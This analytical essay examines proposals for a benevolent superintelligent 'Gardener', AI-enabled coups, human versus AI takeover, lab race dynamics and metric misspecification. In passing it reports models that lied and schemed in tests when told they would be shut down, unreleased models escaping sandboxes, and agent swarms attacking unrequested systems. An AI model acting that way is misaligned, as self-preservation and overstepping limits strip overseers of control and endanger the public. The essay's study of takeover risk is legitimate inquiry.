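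If the machine serves what humanity values, it will refuse to help the head of the laboratory seize power. People could then capture it only before that, while deciding what to train into it. Alexander has this kind of machine in mind, since his Gardener optimises for human values and not for its owner's. He therefore assumes that someone has solved both the technical problem of getting a chosen goal into a machine and the political problem of getting people with a chance at total power to choose somebody else's good.

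The objection from honest error still applies under this generous assumption, though less strongly. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk from AI seriously, wrote about Alexander in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He recalls how often people have planned an economy, designed a perfect city or altered an ecosystem "just so", and learned later that they should have interfered less. He also describes the rationalist answer, that ignorance and weakness caused those failures and a superintelligence would have much less of both.

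That answer has some force, because a machine that could monitor every factory would not make the mistakes of a Soviet ministry that relied on false reports. But people could also judge East German planning by comparing East Germany with West Germany. Under a single world system, they could make no such comparison unless the system deliberately let some places do things differently. An aligned machine might well allow this, because it would know that it could be wrong. The remaining danger would then depend on whether anyone could overrule the machine when an experiment gave evidence against its plans.

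*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Schmachtenberger answers the second question by arguing that the traps end only when nobody who could resist is left, and those are the same people who could correct the harm.

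### Rule without accomplices

Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation. Even absolute monarchs, whom Alexander treats as free of competition, had to keep generals, tax collectors and relatives content, and those who failed often lost the throne. This dependence is bad for policy, because a ruler who must buy off the army has less money for schools. It has also limited what rulers can do, since soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

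*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that AI could remove this limit. In the near term, people with privileged or secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. Later, as AI takes over the work of the state, anyone trying to seize power would need the consent of fewer people. For example, obedient drones could replace conscripts who might refuse to attack a crowd that included their families.

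Tom Davidson studies this danger at Forethought, a research group in Oxford. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he describes three routes to what he calls an AI-enabled coup. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, then activate those loyalties after the army has bought the systems. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's and use it to plan and carry out a takeover. He puts the chance of such a coup at about ten per cent over the next thirty years. This estimate is a judgement, but it is hard to dismiss because, as he told 80,000 Hours, military coups have been common where people could get away with them, and democracy has been the exception over most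 of history.

A ruler whose machines do everything comes much closer than any king to Alexander's ideal of someone free from competition, because the ruler has nobody to buy off. This complicates his argument, since a ruler who needs nobody's support also has nobody to hold them back. Giving people a veto would restore a check, but they would then compete for the veto, and some would sell it.

Seizing a country is easier than seizing the world. Rendall and colleagues report a dispute over whether superintelligence would let one state disarm another, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks rivals could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect spies to erase any lead. If they are right, a captured AI would probably produce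 several well-armed tyrannies still caught in coordination traps with one another, so the world would face both halves of the dilemma.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson doubts that a person in charge of the machine would be safer than the machine in charge of itself, though many people would feel safer that way. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while AI companies try to reward their systems only for good conduct and can monitor them far more closely than anyone monitors a child.

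The fair comparison, however, is between a person who would seize power and an AI that would. If an AI seized power, part of its training must have failed. Davidson thinks the failure might be mainly in its training to accept human control, so it could still have fairly decent values. A person who seized power would probably be more ruthless than average, and more likely than an AI to act out of sadism or revenge.

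Davidson also gives reasons on the other side. Most people value friendship and pleasure, and a dictator with no remaining rivals has less reason to hurt anyone. Companies also increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward getting things done, which may make later systems less kind than those of early 2025, when he was writing. He leans, without much confidence, towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. Harris, speaking three months after Davidson's article first appeared, pointed to models that had lied and schemed in tests when told that they would be shut down or replaced. The two may be describing the same systems, which can be considerate in ordinary conversation and still behave badly under threat. If Davidson is even roughly right, putting a superintelligence under one person's control would not protect against dystopia.

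### The risk of Stalin

Alexander anticipated this objection. He describes politics as a trade-off between tyranny and a lack of coordination. He writes that if one authority coordinates everything, "you risk Stalin", while people with no central authority are stuck in every trap that Moloch can devise. At that point he says only that the problem is really hard, but by the end of the essay he calls a Gardener the only way out. Carlsmith concludes that Alexander has chosen to risk Stalin, "at least substantially".

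This reading seems fair if "risk" keeps its ordinary meaning. Alexander doesn't want a Stalin, and he would consider a machine that behaved like one a failure. But nobody can guarantee that a ruler of the universe will turn out as intended, so anyone who calls installing one the only way is accepting some chance of getting the wrong one.

Carlsmith finds the same willingness in Yudkowsky, who has argued that somebody must use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a machine that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He said he didn't advocate this and meant it as a slight overestimate of the power needed. Even so, Carlsmith asks what else somebody with that much power could do.

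He has a deeper worry about how rationalists describe the contest. In their most abstract picture, a mind is a set of goals plus some power to achieve them. On this view, an AI that conquers the galaxy to make paperclips is wrong only in its goals, since its makers wanted the galaxy too. People who think this way can easily lose sight of why constitutions divide power. The people who wrote constitutions had to share a country with others whose motives they couldn't inspect, so "the goal is to do good" was not enough to reassure them, even though they didn't assume that every ruler would be wicked.

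### When dispersed power is deadly

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that the world can always get by without strong central power. If it could, Alexander's trade-off would be easy to settle. Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

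His main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines that anyone could instead make one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might close physics departments and confiscate batteries, but the secret would get out, and eventually extortionists, fanatics and the merely curious would destroy cities. Nobody knew in advance that such a bomb would turn out to be impossible.

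Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

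Fines and prison wouldn't be enough because of those few people. A penalty deters laboratory A because A wants to come out ahead, but it doesn't deter somebody who is willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, which comes to over eight thousand people today. He estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only five or ten per cent, because even a handful of people could cause a catastrophe with a sufficiently destructive weapon.

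The police would therefore have to stop every attempt beforehand. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a necklace of cameras and microphones, with AI watching the footage and alerting officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than one per cent of world output. Other black balls would tempt governments rather than lone killers, and preventing those disasters would require an authority above states. In a footnote he includes the race to superintelligence among the real cases, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

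Bostrom is just as frank about the dangers of global governance. Four years before Schmachtenberger's conversation with Hagens, he warned that it could create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, political progress might end for good, because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused surveillance system would be what he calls turnkey totalitarianism, because someone could later activate it. He regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build such powers.

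The authority he describes is also much narrower than a Gardener's. It needs only to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to prevent conflicts between states that would devastate civilisation. Engineers might design the surveillance so that several independent parties had to consent before it operated, and each official saw only what the job required. Governments could start with smaller measures, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy the machines that make it. Bostrom warns that these measures protect against only some of the possible dangers. A new discovery might also leave only hours or days to respond, far too little time to build a surveillance system from nothing.

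His argument is strongest against the view that keeping power scattered is always the cautious choice. It supports Alexander less than it first appears to, because the very reliable policing that a vulnerable world needs doesn't have to be done by a machine.

### Competition as a cure

Hanson rejects both Alexander's starting point and his solution. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that competition is responsible for nearly everything that has gone right in the history of life. Life has been competitive for four billion years, including half a billion years of creatures with brains. He thinks most of those creatures' lives were worth living, as were most of the hundred billion human lives so far. If competition destroyed everything of value, he argues, it should have done so by now.

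Hanson's distinctive objection is that large systems decay, and some destroy themselves. When a firm becomes complacent, customers leave for another, and when an empire decays, a neighbour takes its land. He says competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust remedy, and a single world system would remove it. He also expects central rulers to discourage people from settling distant places that would be hard to control. These problems can arise without a wicked ruler, so they are a version of the danger from error, spread over centuries.

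A defender of the Gardener could reply that the machine might keep competition alive beneath it, as a government does among firms. Hanson anticipates this. He accepts that cooperation and competition are often nested inside each other, but says the dispute is about the outermost system. Competition among firms doesn't keep the government above them honest. A superintelligence might maintain itself far better than any empire has, but nobody has seen any system last for millions of years without rivals.

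However, the long record is weaker evidence than it looks. Competition cures decay by letting some competitors fail while others carry on. That works when a failure stays local, as when the Roman empire fell in the west with little effect on China. It doesn't work if a failing competitor can destroy the rest, as it could with a weapon of the kind Bostrom calls a black ball. The record covers four billion years in which no such weapons existed, so it is little guide to how competition would work in a century that has them.

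Hanson also disagrees about how much there is to lose. He accepts that competition will change what his descendants value. If they came to communicate by text and mostly lost interest in music, he wouldn't mind much, and certainly not enough to gamble everything on preventing it. He would accept the gamble only if he were quite sure that every alternative led to almost nothing of value. In the meantime, he recommends testing new institutions on a small scale and copying the ones that work.

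### A sum with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows where these people disagree. The figures are invented, and "ruin" covers both extinction and a permanent tyranny, which for the moment count as equally bad. Suppose the chance of ruin this century is 0.4 if nobody coordinates the world and 0.05 with a good coordinator. A bad coordinator means certain ruin. If *b* is the chance that the coordinator turns out bad, installing one gives this total chance of ruin:

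*b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.95*b*

That is below 0.4 as long as *b* is below 0.35 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.37. A coordinator with a one-in-three chance of turning out like Stalin would therefore be worth the risk.

The answer depends heavily on the first number, the chance of ruin without a coordinator. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, an essay that disagrees with Alexander, gives reasons for thinking it should be lower, taken from an earlier reply called *Moloch Hasn't Won*: perfect competition doesn't exist, changing conditions mean that no strategy is best for long, and the worst outcomes haven't happened, for reasons other than luck. If the chance of ruin is only 0.1, a coordinator is worth having only if *b* is below about 0.05. Hanson's condition is stricter than this calculation requires, because he wants near certainty of ruin before he gambles. But he also thinks ruin is unlikely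 without a coordinator and *b* is high, and either opinion could be enough to reject the bargain.

Davidson's ten per cent can't simply replace *b*, because it estimates the risk of coups in the world as it is, where nobody has yet built a coordinator. At least some of that risk therefore belongs in the first number. A project to build a machine that rules everyone would also attract people who want to rule everyone, which could make *b* much higher.

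Counting tyranny and extinction as equally bad hides another disagreement, about how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. The limit on *b* rises to about 0.78 if tyranny is half as bad, and falls to about 0.18 if it is twice as bad because the tyrant keeps people alive to torment them. Davidson's remarks on sadism and revenge matter because they bear on how bad a tyranny could be.

The sum also leaves out time. Some catastrophes are recoverable, including many that would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, while a tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end. Waiting keeps open the option of installing a coordinator later, but a bad one can't be removed once installed. Suppose *b* is 0.3 today, low enough for the sum to favour going ahead, with a total chance of ruin of about 0.34, and that ten more years of research would bring *b* down to 0.1. If the danger of going without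 a coordinator is spread evenly over the century, those ten years add a chance of ruin of about 0.05, and the total is only 0.19. Waiting is then far better than acting now, even though acting now is better than never acting. If three-quarters of the century's danger fell in that first decade, however, waiting would raise the total to about 0.40, which is worse than acting now.

Risk accumulates over time both with a permanent coordinator and without one. A coordinator with a 5 per cent chance of going bad each century has a 40 per cent chance of having done so within a thousand years, which illustrates Hanson's worry about rot. But a world with a 40 per cent chance of ruin each century would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long. People who reject the coordinator therefore have to believe that the danger will pass or that something else will reduce it.

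The calculation so far compares one ruler with none and leaves out other measures that might reduce the risk. If a treaty, or a modest version of Bostrom's policing, cut the chance of ruin from 0.4 to 0.2, a coordinator would have to carry a risk below 0.2, and the limit on *b* would fall from 0.37 to about 0.16.

Davidson suggested another possibility on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Governments and businesses could give their work to AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people at once, instead of to systems that obey a president or a chief executive. A would-be dictator would then have to get past the AI systems as well as human officials. No single AI would have to rule, but Davidson wants these systems in place before events start to move really fast.

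## The objection that a race cannot produce a benevolent builder

At present the likely builders of the Gardener are a handful of companies racing one another, with governments that want their own side to win. Schmachtenberger argues that builders in that position could not produce a benevolent superintelligence, even if engineers learned how to give a machine any goal they liked.

### From the builder's goals to the machine's

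The argument comes up twice in the 2023 conversation between Schmachtenberger and Hagens. About two hours in, Hagens suggests that profit is the goal of the people who control the AI, not of the AI itself. Schmachtenberger replies that programmers give an AI its goal, and choose one that serves the organisation they work for. An army wants national security, a listed company wants profit, and an academic group wants to advance its field. If the organisation's goals are narrow, its AI will pursue narrow goals far more effectively.

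Schmachtenberger argues that a group wanting a superintelligence "aligned with the thriving of all life in perpetuity" would need to have that goal itself. States don't have it, because each wants to do well relative to the others. Companies have to think about this quarter's profits, and politicians about the next election. Replacing the people in charge wouldn't help much, since any company or state that widened its goals would lose ground to those that didn't. Hagens asks whether small charities could build AI in the service of all life, but doubts it because armies and giant companies would outcompete them, and Schmachtenberger admits that it "doesn't look good".

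If Schmachtenberger is right, the plan for a Gardener is circular. Rationalists want the machine because competitors can't restrain themselves, but only builders who had already escaped the competition could make a benevolent one. A world able to produce such builders would have solved much of the problem already. Even then, he says only that they could "possibly" succeed, because they would at least have no incentive to build something worse.

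### A superintelligence made of people

Schmachtenberger thinks markets and states together form a misaligned superintelligence, and that AI companies are already parts of it. The market rewards some people for inventing new ways to turn the world into dollars, which he likens to a search algorithm, and others for exploiting those inventions as hard as they can, which he likens to an optimisation algorithm. The system is general because it draws on every human skill, and autonomous because nobody directs it. If an oil executive resigns over climate change, the board appoints another and the drilling continues. The head of an AI laboratory who refused to race might be replaced in the same way.

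This helps explain how a company full of worried people can keep doing what worries them. It is weaker evidence that such a system can't build anything benevolent. Markets and states have also produced antibiotics and sharply reduced infant deaths. Schmachtenberger accepts this, and objects only to accounts of progress that leave out the harms. But a system that serves human welfare partly and unevenly might build a machine that does the same, or somewhat better.

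The system also depends on people, who can refuse to do their part, as soldiers sometimes refuse a ruler's orders. Engineers resign and leak documents, and voters vote governments out. This check will weaken as companies hand more of their work to machines.

### Whether a selfish company can build something better than itself

A product doesn't have to share its maker's motives. Companies make smoke alarms for profit, but the alarms still go off in a fire because customers wouldn't buy ones that didn't. Customers likewise want an AI that tells them the truth, and a company whose AI helped people make poisons would have trouble with courts, insurers and its own staff. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both call for conduct that goes well beyond making money for the company. People have also written down better principles than they lived by. Slave owners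 signed the Declaration of Independence, and abolitionists later used its statement that all men are created equal to argue against slavery.

So Schmachtenberger is wrong if he means that an AI must inherit its maker's incentives. A weaker claim seems right: competition gives a company reason to instil values that outsiders can check and that require it to give up little. A company gives up very little by having its chatbot refuse to write a computer virus. A Gardener would have power over its own maker, and if it were impartial it might do things no customer is asking for, such as cancelling the company's lead or giving its profits to the poor.

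*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post from the rationalist community, gives a further reason to expect an AI that serves narrower interests. People in charge of AI projects tend to like power and to somewhat prefer their own values to humanity's average. They could also justify building a machine that takes orders, because it may be easier to make and correct than one with good values of its own. Such a machine would serve the goals of whoever gave the orders.

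Even a machine that sincerely served its company could end up doing what nobody there wanted. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, imagines a board of directors that lets an automated chief executive run the company. At first the machine checks its decisions with the board, but this slows the company down, so the board tells it to decide more and more alone. The board does so even if the machine warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board in the industry does this while wishing the others would stop.

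Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating nearly complete alignment as complete. A system that respects its owners' wishes in 9,999 decisions out of 10,000 has only about a 37 per cent chance of making 10,000 decisions in a row without a lapse. A critic in the same discussion objected that preserving human values would take very few resources, even over cosmic time, so competition need not destroy them. Critch agreed about the long run, but he thinks that early in the race, companies that pursue only growth could quickly overtake those with other goals.

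He concludes that researchers should work less on making AI obey its owners, which companies will pay for anyway, and more on how rival companies and countries could strike bargains. His story supports Schmachtenberger's conclusion without relying on the doubtful premise. In it, competition determines how the company behaves, even though the machine doesn't inherit narrow goals from anybody and the directors may be decent people.

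### The ethical guy

If a single careful laboratory reached superintelligence first, perhaps it wouldn't matter that competition had corrupted all the others.

Schmachtenberger tells Hagens that OpenAI's founders started it because they worried about safety and about DeepMind's lead, that Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to work on safety, and that both companies ended up racing. In each case, he says, somebody reasons, "I'm the ethical guy, so I'll win that race", and plans to use the power for good afterwards. Hagens compares this to a billionaire who understands the coming crisis but keeps accumulating money to give more away later.

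This reasoning is sound for the laboratory that really is the most careful, but laboratories that wrongly believe they are the most careful find it just as convincing. If five laboratories each believe this, at least four are mistaken, and all five have a reason to hurry. That doesn't mean the most careful one should drop out, because the race would then continue among laboratories that are less careful on average.

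The leading laboratory can also take only as much time for precautions as its lead allows. Suppose several laboratories would each finish a dangerous system at some random point in the next five years. On average, the first would finish twenty months before the second if there were two laboratories, but only six months before if there were nine. One careful laboratory among nine would have only a one-in-nine chance of finishing first, even if its precautions took no time. If they took six months, they would typically use up the whole lead.

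In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that the company's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the "race to the top" he has long wanted means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

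One recent case fits his account. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and in mid-November OpenAI announced arrangements for four outside groups to work inside the company. This shows that competition can spread a good practice. But the practice requires fairly little of a company, which can adopt it without giving up its place in the race.

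Amodei admits a "real tension" in the plan. A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is ahead of them, but getting ahead also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily test whether the strategy has been justified overall, because they would have to know how fast and careful the industry would have been without Anthropic.

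Amodei also rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is the ethical guy's reasoning applied to countries. Schmachtenberger describes the same trap, in which governments won't regulate because China wouldn't and they would lose. Amodei may well be right about which governments would use the technology worse, but people in Beijing can make the same argument about Washington, and it makes both sides hurry. Amodei does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a limit that a pure racer would not accept.

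### One decisive step

If a second laboratory could finish a dangerous system a few months after the first safe AI, the careful leader would have to use its lead to prevent that, with a single "pivotal act" of the kind Yudkowsky has called for. The safe AI might sabotage every rival project, for example, rather than burn the world's AI chips. If such an act worked, a careful builder would need to win only once, so it wouldn't matter if races favoured reckless builders as strongly as Schmachtenberger fears.

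In 2022 Critch argued against even planning to shut down other laboratories' work by force, whether or not anyone carries out the plan. A laboratory with such a plan gives the others a reason to fear it, so they will share less with it, trust its promises less, and try harder to beat it. The people who most want to end the race would therefore make it faster and more hostile for years before they had a machine that could end it.

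The laboratory example shows how large the effect could be. Take the version in which a reckless victory is worth only 2.5 points, so that B will hold back if it thinks the chance that A will too is above two in three. Now suppose A plans to shut B down by force if it wins, so that B gets nothing, instead of one point, for holding back while A races. If the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Even if B only suspected such a plan, the effect could be much the same.

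In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) suggests that people who want the world to change course should spread the work over many acts by many people and institutions. He accepts that this would be harder to coordinate, but nobody would have to take such extreme risks. A reader's comment on the post paraphrases Yudkowsky's objection that even Critch's own example, a sort of immune system made of AI, would require steps that are now politically unthinkable.

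The case for a pivotal act rests on what might happen without one. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a future in which more and more people control AI systems that can improve themselves. Each owner could order a system to hide, build up its strength and attack. The owners are in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because whoever attacks first probably wins. But the post also gives good reasons to think the pivotal act would fail. If AI improves gradually, the first system won't be able to melt the world's chips. It would have to break into rival laboratories' computers and then watch for new projects everywhere, and another country might respond with nuclear weapons.

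Neither course looks safe. The post ends with the hope that the first governments to talk with a superhuman AI might grasp the danger, declare a worldwide halt together, and share the benefits so that others join. This is much closer to Critch's view than to one actor seizing control. It would be an agreement among competitors, which Schmachtenberger says has to come first.

### Founding promises and commercial success

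OpenAI is his main example. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought that would be the most trustworthy structure for building and safeguarding a machine with general, human-like abilities. Google, then the leader, was a for-profit company. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, explained in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by opponents of the company's later restructuring, quotes this remark alongside one from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said the aim was for such a machine to go well for humanity, whoever built it.

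OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so it opened a for-profit arm in 2019 and took billions of dollars from Microsoft. Schmachtenberger exaggerates when he tells Hagens that OpenAI had become a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, since the nonprofit's board still had legal control. In November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The following May Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team preparing for superintelligence, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios, Altman thought the best way to achieve safety was to put the technology in many people's hands so that they could get used to it and find its flaws.

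This history is good evidence that a founding purpose and a friendly legal structure can't withstand the need for money and staff on their own, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit kept control. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Schmachtenberger's claim that a listed company has to maximise profit is therefore too strong as a matter of law, though investors can still refuse to fund the next training run.

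In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse. But he points out that in September 2026, when Anthropic was calling for everyone to slow down, it was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public in November. Karpf is willing to grant that the company's concern is sincere, but asks why the industry should police itself.

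Whether the suspicion is fair depends partly on what the companies agree to limit. If every laboratory improves its models at the same reduced speed, the leader keeps its lead, whereas a ceiling on capability lets the others catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for limits on the rate of progress and wrote that a coordinated plan would give companies time for safety without sacrificing commercial advantage. Limiting the rate helps Anthropic, though it may also be the only kind of limit that a leading company would accept.

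### Trying to slow down together

Amodei had become convinced that careful companies were no longer enough, because AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan had three steps, of which Anthropic could take only the first alone: outside evaluators in every leading company, common standards and speed limits across the industry in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

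*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. The company paused training again in September after another escape. These unilateral pauses count against any claim that a company in a race can never hold back. But OpenAI acted after its own systems had escaped, which endangered the company as well as everyone else, and it later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

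Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued the companies, accusing them of making an illegal deal. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue an agreement to slow down would make the subscriptions worth less. They object to "collective restraint", but not to a company deciding by itself to go slower.

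If that view of the law prevailed, a company could legally choose the move that gets it only one point in the laboratory example, but could not arrange for its rival to make the same move. Critch had briefly mentioned antitrust law as one reason his imaginary boards failed to strike a bargain. A complaint isn't a ruling, however, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety, while Altman saw no need to wait for one.

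The government has sent mixed signals. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". But by November, Amodei could point to a White House accord on superintelligence that favoured steps like his outside evaluators, and to a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

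On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which was that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

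Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is harsh criticism of a first draft, but the proposal has no inspectors or penalties, so it leaves the incentive to defect unchanged.

Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published his company's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate. Laboratories rarely share such figures. He called the measure an excellent research tool, but wrote that as the basis for a limit it has drawbacks that a complete system would need to offset. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, models learn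 to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A company at the limit could therefore stop improving the first stage and put its money into reinforcement learning.

Competition also makes AI developers harder to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR gave its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers go faster. That reason is sensible in a race, but the removal means that rivals and the public have to take much of the assessment on trust.

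Defenders of the careful leader can fairly say that these companies have behaved better than the payoff table and the builder argument predict. They have paused, given evaluators access and shared figures they could have kept secret. Yet none of them has left the race, and their leaders say they need common rules to slow down much further. When Anthropic published measurements of the pace of its own research, it warned that it would expect the numbers to change if companies coordinated. That is close to Schmachtenberger's view that conduct depends on the situation as much as on the people.

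The circle he describes may be easier to break than he suggests. The builders would need much less coordination than the machine was meant to supply, because a few companies and two governments would have to restrain themselves for some years, while a Gardener would have to restrain everybody indefinitely. But a Gardener, able to overrule every company and government, would far exceed the limits now under discussion. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

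## The objection that no stated goal captures what matters

Schmachtenberger thinks any goal engineers could state for a superintelligence would leave out something that matters, and that a machine strong enough to end the multipolar traps would also be strong enough to destroy whatever they had left out. This objection applies even if the laboratory has escaped the race, nobody has seized its machine, and its engineers can give the machine any goal they like.

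### Why a longer list might not help

Schmachtenberger makes this argument near the end of his conversation with Hagens. A machine told to maximise economic output could do so through war and addiction, because both increase spending. Its builders might therefore add a measure of inequality, then one of carbon emissions, and so on up to a hundred. The machine could still improve all hundred by damaging something they didn't cover. Schmachtenberger concludes that "the metric set that is definable is not the right metric set", and compares this to the idea in the Tao Te Ching that nobody can put the eternal Tao into words.

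Some of what matters is also unknown to everyone, so nobody could add it to the list. For example, engineers around 1930 chose certain chemicals for refrigerators because they didn't catch fire or poison people. Nobody listing safety measures then would have thought of the ozone layer, which those chemicals later damaged.

The damage doesn't require bad intentions. Schmachtenberger imagines a world hunger agency whose budget depends on how many people it feeds. Fertilisers and pesticides help it feed more people, but they ruin topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. Managers who used less of them to protect the soil would miss their targets and lose their funding. If the agency became better at its job, it would feed more people and do more of this damage.

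Schmachtenberger calls the missing ingredient wisdom. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and wisdom as the ability to see the difference between what would score best on the chosen measures and what one should do, and to hold back when the two differ. He draws on the physicist David Bohm, who blamed humanity's crises on a habit of perceiving parts instead of wholes, which lets people benefit one part at the expense of another, sometimes without noticing. Another source is the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who describes two human capacities as a master that perceives the whole without words or symbols and an emissary that picks out whatever is useful for a goal. Schmachtenberger thinks the emissary has taken over, and that AI extends the emissary's abilities without the master's.

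Wisdom in this sense combines knowledge with motive. A machine that could predict people well would know that they don't want prosperity built on addiction, but whether it cared would depend on its goals. A superintelligence might therefore have much of the knowledge, and the contrast between wisdom and intelligence doesn't prove that it must lack the motive. McGilchrist's account could support a stronger conclusion, since a machine trained on text might never perceive something that only wordless attention reveals. But Schmachtenberger gives no way to test this, and people have put much of what they care about into words.

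### A budget of ten

The harm an omission does depends on what the machine leaves out. Suppose a machine divides a budget of 10 between two goods. Its builders measure *x*, which might be income, but not *y*, which might be time with friends. People's welfare is √*x* + √*y* in one version of the example and ln *x* + ln *y* in the other, where ln is the natural logarithm. In both versions, each extra unit of a good adds less welfare than the one before.

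| *x* | *y* | √*x* + √*y* | ln *x* + ln *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit as *y* nears 0 |

The best split is five of each. A machine that maximizes only *x* will take everything from *y*. With square roots, which suit a good that people can live without, this cuts welfare from 4.47 to 3.16, a loss of 29 per cent, the largest possible. With logarithms, which suit a good that people can't live without, such as breathable air, the loss has no limit.

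Schmachtenberger's claim that adding measures doesn't help is right if people are likely to forget something essential, but too strong if they are likely to forget only things that are pleasant to have. Suppose welfare is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of ten goods, and a machine with a budget of 10 measures only nine of them. It achieves a welfare of 9.49 when the best possible is 10, a loss of 5 per cent. With a hundred goods, a budget of 100 and one omission, the loss is half a per cent, so adding measures does help. If welfare is a sum of logarithms instead, one omission is still enough to cause unlimited loss, however long the list. People can overlook something essential, as they did with the ozone layer.

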